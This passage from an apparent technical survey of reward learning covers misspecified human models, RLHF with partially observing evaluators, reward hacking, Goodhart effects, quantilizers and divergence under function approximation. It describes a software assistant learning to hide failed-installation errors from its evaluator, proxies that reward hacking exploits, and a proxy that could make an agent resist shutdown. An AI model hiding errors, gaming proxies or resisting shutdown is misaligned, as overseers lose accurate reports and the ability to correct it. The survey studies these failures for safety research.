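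Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a learner can infer human values from data if it is given a few assumptions about the planner and the reward. People must share some assumptions of this kind that they did not get from observation alone, because they constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree.

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the examples above. Suppose people take better actions more often than worse ones, and equally good actions equally often. The rider who always chooses the worst way to the top contradicts this, and so does a person with zero reward who always presses the same button. A person who likes doing what they do satisfies the assumption, but we can test for this by rewiring the lift.

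The argument therefore shows that values can't be learned from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that we need to know much about human psychology. However, even this weak assumption is false of people who regularly make the same mistake. Kosoy's sane advisor can make mistakes most of the time, but her agent already knows the reward.

### Which errors about people are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before it leads to the wrong values. Let f map a reward to the behaviour the learner's model predicts, and let g map it to how people actually behave. If the true reward is R, the learner with unlimited data settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless by a strict standard if R′ ranks all policies in the same order as R, and by a weaker standard if R′ and R have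 the same optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a model f of human behaviour would lead to an acceptable reward when correct, an error in the model is harmless exactly when people behave as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their own. They also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

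One standard human model assumes that people act optimally. Under this test, a learner that uses this model can tolerate no error on the weaker standard. It treats whatever people do as optimal, so if they act suboptimally, it learns a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality works under much weaker conditions. In each state, the best action under its learned reward is the one people take most often. It therefore finds the right optimal policies however people distribute their mistakes, as long as they take every action sometimes and the actions they take most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

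Under the strict standard, this learner can be wrong only about how consistent the person is. As with comparisons, that error only rescales the rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the person is more consistent in some states than in others, the learner may scale the rewards differently in different states and get the ranking wrong.

Impatience is a more serious problem. Suppose a person's true penalty for trampling the flower bed is 3, and they act on a discount factor of 0.5 but would endorse 0.9 on reflection. With a discount factor of 0.5, crossing is worth −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2 and the path is worth 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25, so they usually cross. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and knows everything except the penalty, infers from their choices at the start cell that the penalty is 0.96, because it attributes the effect of their impatience to a weaker concern for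 the flowers. The robot then crosses, although with γ = 0.9 and the true penalty, the path is worth 7.29 and crossing only 6.

If the true penalty is 4, the same person usually takes the path, and the learner infers a penalty of 1.96. This is less than half the true figure, but the robot still takes the path. The error causes harm only when the robot moves to the garden with a six-move detour, where the learned reward favours crossing but the true reward favours the detour. A model of human behaviour that works well in one place may therefore fail in another.

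### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person who compares two runs may not have seen everything that happened in them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's comparisons and trains a policy on that reward. Developers widely use RLHF for chatbots.

In this model, the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the expected returns under that belief. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything learns how good each run looks to the evaluator. With unlimited data, it picks the policy that looks best on average, which may not be the best one.

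Let J be a policy's true expected return and J_obs the return that the evaluator believes it has. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate, counting runs that the evaluator underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate, counted in the same way. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, which requires a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by misleading the evaluator more. They call a smaller E⁻ overjustification, because the policy gives up some true return to avoid looking worse than it is. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

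In one example, a software assistant has installed a graphics driver and can try to install a second package, CUDA. The penalty is 5 if the installation fails, 6 if it fails and the assistant hides the error messages, and 0 if the assistant skips the installation. The evaluator sees only a log, which is the same for a hidden failure as for a skipped installation.

Suppose an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The evaluator then expects a penalty of 0.5 × 6 = 3, less than the penalty of 5 for a visible failure. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant hides errors, so it learns to hide them. It stops only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

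But a suspicious evaluator can lead the assistant to act just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to skip it, and the evaluator is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure. Skipping then appears to have a return of −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure, so the assistant attempts the installation and logs the errors.

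More comparisons don't help, because the learner has already learned exactly what the evaluator thinks. The learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator saw and believed. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons then determine the returns up to a constant and changes that leave all the evaluator's expectations the same. Sometimes no such changes exist, and then small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

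In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average reward for the two kinds of success. The learned reward can therefore be enormous for success with hidden errors, and the assistant may still hide them.

Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated evaluator, and the learner knew the evaluator's exact choice probabilities. The standard method failed in all four, while the method that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the comparisons would leave the answer ambiguous.

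### A reward written for a different world

People can also be wrong about the environment when they write a reward. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer wants the safe outcome but confuses the switches and rewards the wrong one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no single reward that produces the desired outcome both in the real world and in the world as the designer imagines it. They conclude that we should look for what the designer expected the robot to do rather than for one true reward.

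The proof relies on the robot being unable to act after it reaches an end state, which means the designer can reward only the pressing of a switch. If the designer could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would work in both worlds, just as a reward for arriving at the top floor still works after the lift is rewired. But designers also leave things out of a reward because they think those things are impossible, and the proposal is more useful in those cases.

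In this framework, an expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits some set of states. The algorithm handles two kinds of expectation, that the robot must visit certain states and that it must avoid others. It infers these expectations from the designer's reward and the designer's beliefs about the environment.

1. It finds every state that no optimal policy would visit in the world the designer imagines. The designer may have wanted the robot to avoid any of these.
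2. It finds every state that all optimal policies would visit there. The designer may have wanted the robot to reach any of these.
3. It looks for a policy in the real environment that meets all these possible expectations. If there is none, it asks the designer about some of the states in conflict and tries again.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot believes that a fence surrounds the flower bed, and so writes no penalty for trampling it. A robot that maximised this reward would cross the flower bed if there were no fence. But the best policy in the world the designer imagines is to take the path, so the algorithm treats the flower bed as a state to avoid and also takes the path.

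The algorithm can also detect the forgotten gas pipe if the list of states includes a burst pipe. The pipe never bursts in the world the designer imagines, so the burst state is one to avoid. Both routes to the door now conflict with a possible expectation, so the robot asks before delivering anything.

In tests on grids of up to 144 cells, the algorithm made fewer than 15 queries on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method, inverse reward design, made no queries and usually violated at least one expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim that their method never violates any. But as printed, their constraint for states the robot must visit only requires a visit frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies. For the guarantee to hold, the minimum frequency must be a small positive number.

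It also requires knowing what the designer believes about the environment and assumes that the designer plans perfectly given those beliefs. If the designer wrongly thought that crossing the flower bed was optimal under the reward they wrote, the algorithm would infer the wrong expectations.

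## Whether a small error in the reward stays small

A reward that people write or teach will usually be slightly wrong, so an alignment guarantee has to bound the harm this can do. The error does little harm if it is small for every state and action, but if it is small only on average, it can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

### When the error is small everywhere

If the learned reward differs from the true one by at most ε for every state and action, any policy's value differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two rewards, as in the test across many environments.

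Let V be value under the true reward and V̂ value under the learned one. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. The regret of π̂ is

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is at most zero, because no policy beats π̂ under the learned reward. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

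No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a robot must choose one of two actions and repeat it forever. The first has true reward 1 and the second has true reward 0.98, but the learned reward is 0.99 for both. The robot may therefore pick the second and lose 0.02 on every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total loss is 0.2, which equals the bound for ε = 0.01.

A small error in the reward can still change what the robot does. On the six-cell grid, the robot takes the path if the penalty for trampling the flowers is above 1.71. If the true penalty is 1.75 and the learned one is 1.70, the robot tramples the flowers on every delivery. Such a small error changes the route only because the two routes are almost equally good, so the regret is 0.04. The bound limits this loss of reward but not the number of flowers trampled.

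### When the error is small on average

Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error on some data, and a small average error is a much weaker condition. Suppose a robot chooses once between two actions. Action a has a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 1. Action b has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1.1. If b makes up 1% of the data, the average error is only 0.011, but the robot picks b and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

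The data were a poor guide because the robot's behaviour differs from the behaviour they record. The regret is at most the average error along π\* plus the average error along π̂. Good demonstrations can make the error along π\* small, but the error along π̂ depends on what the robot does after training, and the robot tends to choose actions whose rewards the learner has overestimated.

We can still get a guarantee from the average error if the data include every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share m of the data, the error for any pair is at most the average error divided by m. On the grid, with 20 pairs in equal shares, an average error of 0.001 means that no pair's error exceeds 0.02, so the regret is at most 0.4 when γ = 0.9. With four million pairs in equal shares, the average error would have to be 200,000 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

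In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions under which the learned reward can still lead to high regret.

They also show that similar problems persist under regularisation, which penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. In RLHF, the penalty is usually λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(learned reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

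Let λ = 0.1, and suppose the reference policy picks b once in a thousand choices. If the learned reward for b is 1.7, the average error is only 0.0017, but the regularised robot picks b 52% of the time. If the reference policy picks b once in a million choices, a learned reward of 2.4 makes the robot pick b 55% of the time, with an average error of 0.0000024. The reward needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically as the action becomes rarer, so the average error can shrink towards zero while the regret stays above one half.

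### Proxies that can never mislead

One could instead look for a proxy reward that is safe to optimise however far its values are from those of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable on that set, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never decreases the true return.

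In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't randomize which rooms it cleans. Leaving out the kitchen does no harm, because it is worth no more than either other room.

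This no longer holds once the robot can randomise. A policy of cleaning only the attic, half of the time, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5 each, while a policy of always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite MDP. If all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The main idea of the proof is geometric:

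1. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in which return rises fastest.
2. If both directions exist and they differ, we can find a change in occupancy that raises one return and lowers the other.
3. Start from a policy that takes every action with some positive probability. We can change its occupancy measure slightly in any direction the environment permits, including this one, and the two rewards disagree about whether the change is an improvement.

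The same argument applies within the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help. But useful unhackable proxies always exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the deterministic ones.

This theorem doesn't contradict the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ). Flower penalties of 1.70 and 1.75 are hackable, but any two policies that they rank in opposite orders differ only slightly in true return. A proxy counts as hackable even if it can mislead only by a little. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies that no learner would find. For example, a policy that solves climate change would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it.

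### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a slight error that leads to the worst possible outcome. Their example has three states, which we can interpret as the stages of a delivery:

| State | True reward | If the robot moves | If it stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for a parcel | 0 | Gets one with probability 1/15 | Keeps waiting |
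| Carrying a parcel | −1 | Delivers it | Keeps carrying |
| Parcel delivered | 20 | Returns to waiting | Returns to waiting |

The goal is to maximise the average reward per step. A robot that always moves completes a delivery every 17 steps on average and gets a reward of 19 for it, so its average reward is 19/17 ≈ 1.12 per step.

The robot gets a negative reward while carrying a parcel but a large positive one for delivering it. Starting from the carrying state, it earns 19 over two steps, compared with about 2.2 over an average two steps, so carrying has a value of 16.8 relative to waiting. By the same reasoning, having just delivered has a relative value of 18.9.

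Suppose the proxy reward is 0.87 times the true reward plus 0.13 times the relative value. The proxy reward for carrying is then 0.87 × (−1) + 0.13 × 16.8 = 1.31, and the proxy reward for a delivery is 19.9. A robot that keeps delivering averages (1.31 + 19.9)/17 ≈ 1.24 per step under the proxy, while a robot that picks up one parcel and holds it forever averages 1.31. The second policy is therefore optimal under the proxy, but its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

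Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight on the relative value, however small, has this effect if deliveries are valuable enough and parcels rare enough. The problem arises when the robot can reach the highest reward only rarely but can stay indefinitely in a state that usually leads to that reward.

The earlier bound still holds here. The proxy is wrong by 2.31 for carrying, and the robot loses 2.12 per step, which is less than 2 × 2.31. An error of 2.31 is about twice what the best policy earns per step, though it is small compared with the 20 a delivery is worth. To judge whether a reward is accurate enough, we should therefore compare its errors with the average reward per step, not the largest reward.

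Learners can easily make this mistake if people judge a short piece of a run by where it is heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can equal the relative value plus a constant if people compare single moves this way but the learner assumes that people count only the rewards received. With that learned reward, the robot in the delivery example holds the parcel forever even if a delivery is worth only 1.08.

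The faulty proxy rewards the robot on every step that it carries a parcel, whereas potential shaping would subtract the bonus for picking up the parcel by the time the robot is waiting again. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the same error could make an agent resist shutdown. If the person wants the agent to switch itself off, and the proxy rewards progress toward shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep collecting those rewards.

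### Stopping before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this in gridworlds, tree-shaped environments and random MDPs with up to 512 states. They trained policies on proxy rewards with increasing intensity, and the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

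For example, suppose a robot visits the kitchen and the study once each per run and chooses how often to clean each room. The proxy reward is 3 for cleaning the kitchen and 1 for the study. The true reward is 3 for the kitchen but −1 for the study, because the owner is working there. Rewards are not discounted, and the robot starts by cleaning each room half of the time.

The robot increases its proxy return fastest by raising the kitchen's frequency three times as quickly as the study's. When the kitchen reaches 100%, the study is at 67%, and the true return has risen from 1 to 2.33. After that, the robot can improve the proxy return only by cleaning the study more often. By the time the study also reaches 100%, the true return has fallen to 2.

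Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping in time, based on an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They measure this angle in the space of occupancy measures, where the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Suppose training is about to change the occupancy measure in a direction that makes an angle φ with the proxy. The true reward could make an angle of up to φ + θ with that direction. As long as this is below 90°, the change improves the true return. The proxy return per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the condition becomes

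gain in proxy return per unit of distance > sin θ × length of the proxy reward.

The robot should stop as soon as this fails. (The inequality in the paper's pseudocode points the wrong way, but its corollary states the rule correctly.)

In the cleaning example, the proxy has length √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 and makes an angle of 36.9° with the true reward, so the threshold is 3.16 × sin 36.9° = 1.90. The gain per unit of distance is 3.16 while the robot is changing both frequencies. When only the study's frequency is left to change, the gain drops to 1, which is below the threshold, so the robot stops at a true return of 2.33.

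The robot would stop just as early if the owner did want the study cleaned, and would then needlessly lose a third of a point. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall in true return, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The method gives no protection if θ is too small. With an assumed bound of 15°, the threshold would be 0.82, and the robot would still clean the study every time. If the designer may have forgotten something more important than everything in the proxy, a bound that allows for this could be close to 90°, and the robot would hardly learn anything.

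### Sampling from the better part of trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits optimisation without any bound on the angle. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, motivates it with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the choices people usually make. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q, even if the harm of each action is unknown. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times as high.

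Suppose there is a third action c, alongside a and b from before, with a true and a learned reward of 0. Suppose also that people choose a 50% of the time, b 1% and c 49%. The top tenth of these choices by learned reward consists of all the b choices and some of the a choices, so the quantilizer picks b 10% of the time and a 90%. Its true reward is 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for people and 0 for a robot that maximises the learned reward. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would always pick b.

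A quantilizer can't make much use of actions that people almost never take. With q = 0.1, if people take an action once in a million choices, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000, even if the action is excellent.

Quantilizing repeated choices separately is a further problem. If a robot does this for 20 choices with q = 0.1, some runs can become 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* therefore proposes choosing a whole policy at once and treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward. It shows that with ordinary discounting, the resulting policy needs no memory of the past and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

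We can limit a whole policy through its occupancy measure. If the robot visits no state-action pair more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does, then it incurs at most 1/q times as much of any unknown penalty. These limits are linear in the occupancy measure, so we can add them to the linear programme for constrained MDPs.

### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a trusted policy to define and prevent reward hacking. The proxy must have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it can produce a policy with a lower true return than the trusted policy.

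Their remedy penalises the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If we scale both measures to sum to 1 and call them d for the new policy and d₀ for the trusted one, the divergence is

χ² = Σ d(s, a)²/d₀(s, a) − 1.

It is zero when the policies behave alike and becomes very large when the new policy often does things that the trusted policy rarely does. The new policy must never do anything that the trusted policy never does.

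Measure each reward's improvement over the trusted policy in units of that reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

We can derive this in three steps.

1. Shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error term W, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
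2. Under the new policy, the mean of W can be above zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √χ².
3. The proxy improvement is therefore at most ρ times the true improvement plus √((1 − ρ²) χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

If people's choices are the trusted policy in the example with three actions, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.976 with the true one, but optimising it is still disastrous. For a robot that always picks b, χ² is 99 and the true reward falls by 1 standard deviation, just within the bound's limit of 1.01. For a robot that always picks a, χ² is 1 and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.78 standard deviations.

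Maximising the right-hand side of the bound gives a robot that picks a 97% of the time and b 3%:

| Policy | Learned reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's choices | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Maximise the learned reward | 1.10 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| χ² penalty | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will improve on the trusted policy. If no policy makes the right-hand side positive, the safe choice is to keep the trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to give a bound of this kind, because small changes in behaviour can add up.

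Suppose a robot works in a greenhouse with a one-way door to a storeroom, and γ = 0.999. At each step in the greenhouse, the trusted policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going through the door, so it spends about 1% of its discounted time in the storeroom. A policy with a 1 in 100 chance spends 91% of its discounted time there. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is about 0.005, but the χ² divergence between their state occupancies is 83. When there is only a single choice, as in the example with three actions, action probabilities and occupancies are the same.

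*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition with a max-min method, which looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. When there are finitely many states and actions, the method can estimate the occupancy measure by counting visits in sampled runs. Larger environments require a trained network instead. A later section covers how the penalty performed in those environments.

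### What each method must know in advance

Early stopping, quantilizers and the χ² penalty all guard against the worst true reward consistent with some assumption about the proxy. If the assumption is that the error is at most ε everywhere, these precautions are unnecessary, because the worst case lowers every policy's value by the same amount, ε/(1 − γ). Weaker assumptions are more realistic, but they need to be justified.

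| Method | What it guarantees | What it must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping | Training stops before the true return can fall | An upper bound on the angle between the rewards, and the occupancy measures during training |
| Quantilizer | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | A base distribution whose expected harm is tolerable even when multiplied by 1/q |
| χ² penalty | A lower bound on the improvement over the trusted policy | A trusted policy and a lower bound on the correlation |

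The correlation is hard to establish because a sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it ignores a disaster with a true reward of −1,000, which the trusted policy causes once in a million steps. The other rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The true correlation is then 0.45, but a sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing the disaster, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1. Setting ρ = 1 removes the penalty, so nothing keeps the robot away from the disaster.

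A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause this disaster at most ten times as often as the trusted policy, or at most once in 100,000 steps, even if nobody had foreseen it. Its guarantee depends on whether the trusted behaviour is safe, which people can often judge from long experience, and not on how well the proxy measures their values. For rare disasters, this makes the quantilizer's assumption the easier one to defend, although the robot gains less from optimisation.

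People can also reduce the error where it matters by correcting the learned reward for every state-action pair that the trained robot's policy visits, then retraining the robot and repeating the process. Each round either corrects at least one entry or leaves a policy whose learned return equals its true return. On the six-cell grid, this takes at most 20 corrections. Any remaining regret comes from underestimating the best policy's return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses feedback to repair a proxy, and proves under its own assumptions that optimising the repaired reward never gives a lower true return than a reference policy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to ask for more information about the true reward. People could then correct the reward before the robot acts on the error, which matters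 most if the error concerns a hazard such as a lift shaft.

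## Which proofs survive without the table

A robot that navigates by camera cannot store a table with an entry for every state. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the robot will almost never see the same state twice. It has to use function approximation, estimating values or policies with a parameterised function such as a neural network. The function has far fewer parameters than there are states, so each update changes the estimates for many states.

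Some guarantees do not require a table. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies for any number of states, and spot checks on randomly chosen states work for any fixed policy. Other proofs use assumptions that are easy to satisfy only in small problems.

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | What can replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finitely many policies | Existence of an ethical weight | A smallest ethical loss for any wrong action |
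| Convergence to an optimal policy | Designed and learned rewards | A bound on the error in the action values |
| Visits to every state and action | Q-learning, bounds from average reward error | Data that cover every combination of features |
| Exact planning | Short tests of rational agents, assistance games | Direct checks of behaviour |
| Known transition probabilities | Shields, linear programmes | A small model of the hazard alone |

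### Infinitely many policies

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' proof that a large enough ethical weight exists requires finitely many policies. We can drop this requirement if we assume that every action is either ethically optimal or lowers the best achievable ethical value by at least some m > 0, and that unethical behaviour never gains the agent more than D on its own task. A policy that takes an unethical action in some state then gains at most D and loses at least wm from that state onward, where w is the ethical weight. It therefore can't be optimal once w exceeds D/m, however many states there are.

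Continuous problems often have no such gap. Suppose the delivery robot can pass the flower bed at any distance. Passing u metres closer than the safe distance saves time worth u, but has probability u² of trampling a flower, which carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty has weight w, the robot maximises u − wu², so it passes 1/(2w) metres too close. No finite weight makes it ethical by the strict definition. But with w = 50 it passes only a centimetre too close and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trampling a flower, which most designers would accept.

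Exact planning is harder to replace. Qian, Storkey and He (2026) point out in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent can learn the optimal values perfectly and still fail to choose the actions that maximise them. Testing an agent's values therefore has the same weakness as testing its reward weights, because neither test establishes how the agent will act.

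A shield works even if a network chooses the actions. But if the input comes from a camera, the images have to be translated into states of the shield's model, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that translation.

### A margin of 0.012

The embedding theorem describes optimal policies, but a network rarely finds one exactly. In the Public Civility Game, where an agent should push garbage into a wastebasket on its way to a goal, we can calculate how close to optimal the network's policy must be.

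Suppose a network estimates every optimal action value to within ε, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. The network may underestimate the best action by ε and overestimate another by ε, so the agent's choice can be up to 2ε worse than the best. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

At weight w, the total value of the ethical policy is 0.59 + 2.4w. The regimented policy, which obeys the norm but bins the garbage less often, has a total value of 1.43 + 1.2w. The ethical policy is therefore better by 1.2w − 0.84. Ruling out the regimented policy requires 2ε/(1 − γ) to be smaller than this margin. Since γ = 0.7, ε must be below 0.15 times the margin.

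| Ethical weight | Margin | Error allowed by the general bound | Error allowed at the deciding move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 0.012 | 0.0018 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.054 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.234 | 6.5 |

At a weight of 0.71, the general bound allows an error of less than a hundredth of a percent of the reward for reaching the goal. This is stricter than necessary, because the bound accounts for a possible mistake at every step. The two policies differ only on the fifth move, where binning the garbage is worth 10w − 7, or 0.1, more than entering the goal. An error below 0.05 is enough to get that move right. At the start, the difference in value is only 0.012, because it is discounted over four moves and the policies differ in only half of the runs.

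The weight alone is a poor guide to the margin. In their 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the ethical rewards by ten, so the threshold rises from 0.7 to 7, and a weight of 7.1 gives the same margin of 0.012. In another 2021 version of the game, where the regimented agent never bins the garbage, the threshold is again 0.7, but the margin is twice as large, at 2.4w − 1.68.

Raising the weight widens the margin because the weight multiplies the ethical policy's advantage of 1.2 in ethical reward, while the policy's loss of 0.84 on the agent's task stays the same. Raising it from 0.71 to 2 makes the allowed error ε 130 times larger. Because the number of samples needed grows as ε⁻², this reduces the number needed by a factor of thousands, even after accounting for the larger rewards.

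But a very large weight can keep the agent from completing its own task. At w = 100, binning the garbage earns 1,000, so a network whose errors are 1% of that can be off by 10. Once the garbage is in the basket, the agent loses only 7 for each wasted move, and an error of 10 can hide that loss. The agent might then never reach its goal. The weight also multiplies any mistake in the ethical reward.

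Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight, which is a sensible choice when the learner is exact. For an approximate learner, a designer should choose a weight whose margin comfortably exceeds the expected error.

### A value estimate that grows without limit

With function approximation, the error in the action values may not shrink at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997).

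Suppose state A leads to state B, where the robot stays. All rewards are 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The robot estimates the value of A as θ and the value of B as 2θ, where θ is a single adjustable number. Setting θ to 0 would make both estimates exactly right.

When the robot updates its estimate for A, it moves θ towards the discounted estimate for B, which is γ × 2θ. The change is therefore proportional to

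2γθ − θ = (2γ − 1)θ.

If γ is above ½, a positive θ grows. Raising the estimate for A raises the estimate for B by twice as much, so the target rises faster than the estimate for A. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 1.08, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its starting value. With a table, the entry for B would not change, and the entry for A would settle at 0.9 times the entry for B.

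Updates at B move θ back toward zero. The error there is 2γθ − 2θ, and a change in θ changes the estimate by twice as much, so the update is proportional to −4(1 − γ)θ. With γ = 0.9, an update at A adds 0.8θ and an update at B subtracts 0.4θ, each times the step size. To first order in the step size, θ shrinks if the robot updates B more than twice as often as A. A robot that learns from its own visits meets this condition because it spends nearly all its time in B. But if it learns from recorded data in which A and B are equally common, θ grows without limit.

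With only one action per state, this update is the same as Q-learning's. The example combines three ingredients that Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad:

- function approximation,
- bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate towards another,
- off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are safe together. However, the convergence result that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites for an agent learning from its own behaviour covers only linear functions. Agents that learn from recordings of trusted people are off-policy by design, so the risk of combining all three directly affects alignment methods.

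Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, prove that two changes stabilise Q-learning with linear functions. The agent computes its targets from a frozen copy of the parameters, which it refreshes only occasionally, and it cuts off the copy's estimates at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The expected error then falls to any chosen level above

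approximation error/(1 − γ),

after a number of samples that grows as ε⁻², up to logarithms. The approximation error measures how badly the linear functions can fit the result of one exact Bellman update. The proof still assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action.

Stability does not imply accuracy. Suppose A and B are equally common in the data and θ starts above 0. With a frozen copy alone, each refresh multiplies θ by 1.08 if the robot fits its targets exactly, so θ keeps growing. Cutting off the estimates at 10 stops the growth, but θ settles at 5.4. The robot then values A at 5.4 and B at 10, although both are worth 0. This is consistent with the theorem's bound, whose last term is 36 in this example, more than any possible value.

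Neural networks often do better than these examples suggest. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of a deep Q-network on each of 57 Atari games, three times each, and no estimate grew without limit. But in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, some estimates exceeded 100, the highest value possible in those games. Estimates often passed a million before returning to a plausible range. Larger networks had this problem more often, although the team had expected them to behave more like tables.

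*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) reports that normalising the inputs to a linear function makes it converge on another standard counterexample, Baird's from 1995. Such fixes make divergence less of a practical problem, but they don't give the error bound of 0.0018 that the embedding guarantee would need at a weight of 0.71.

### Problems with linear structure

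Stronger guarantees are possible if the environment itself has a simple structure. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of d known features φ(s, a), and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

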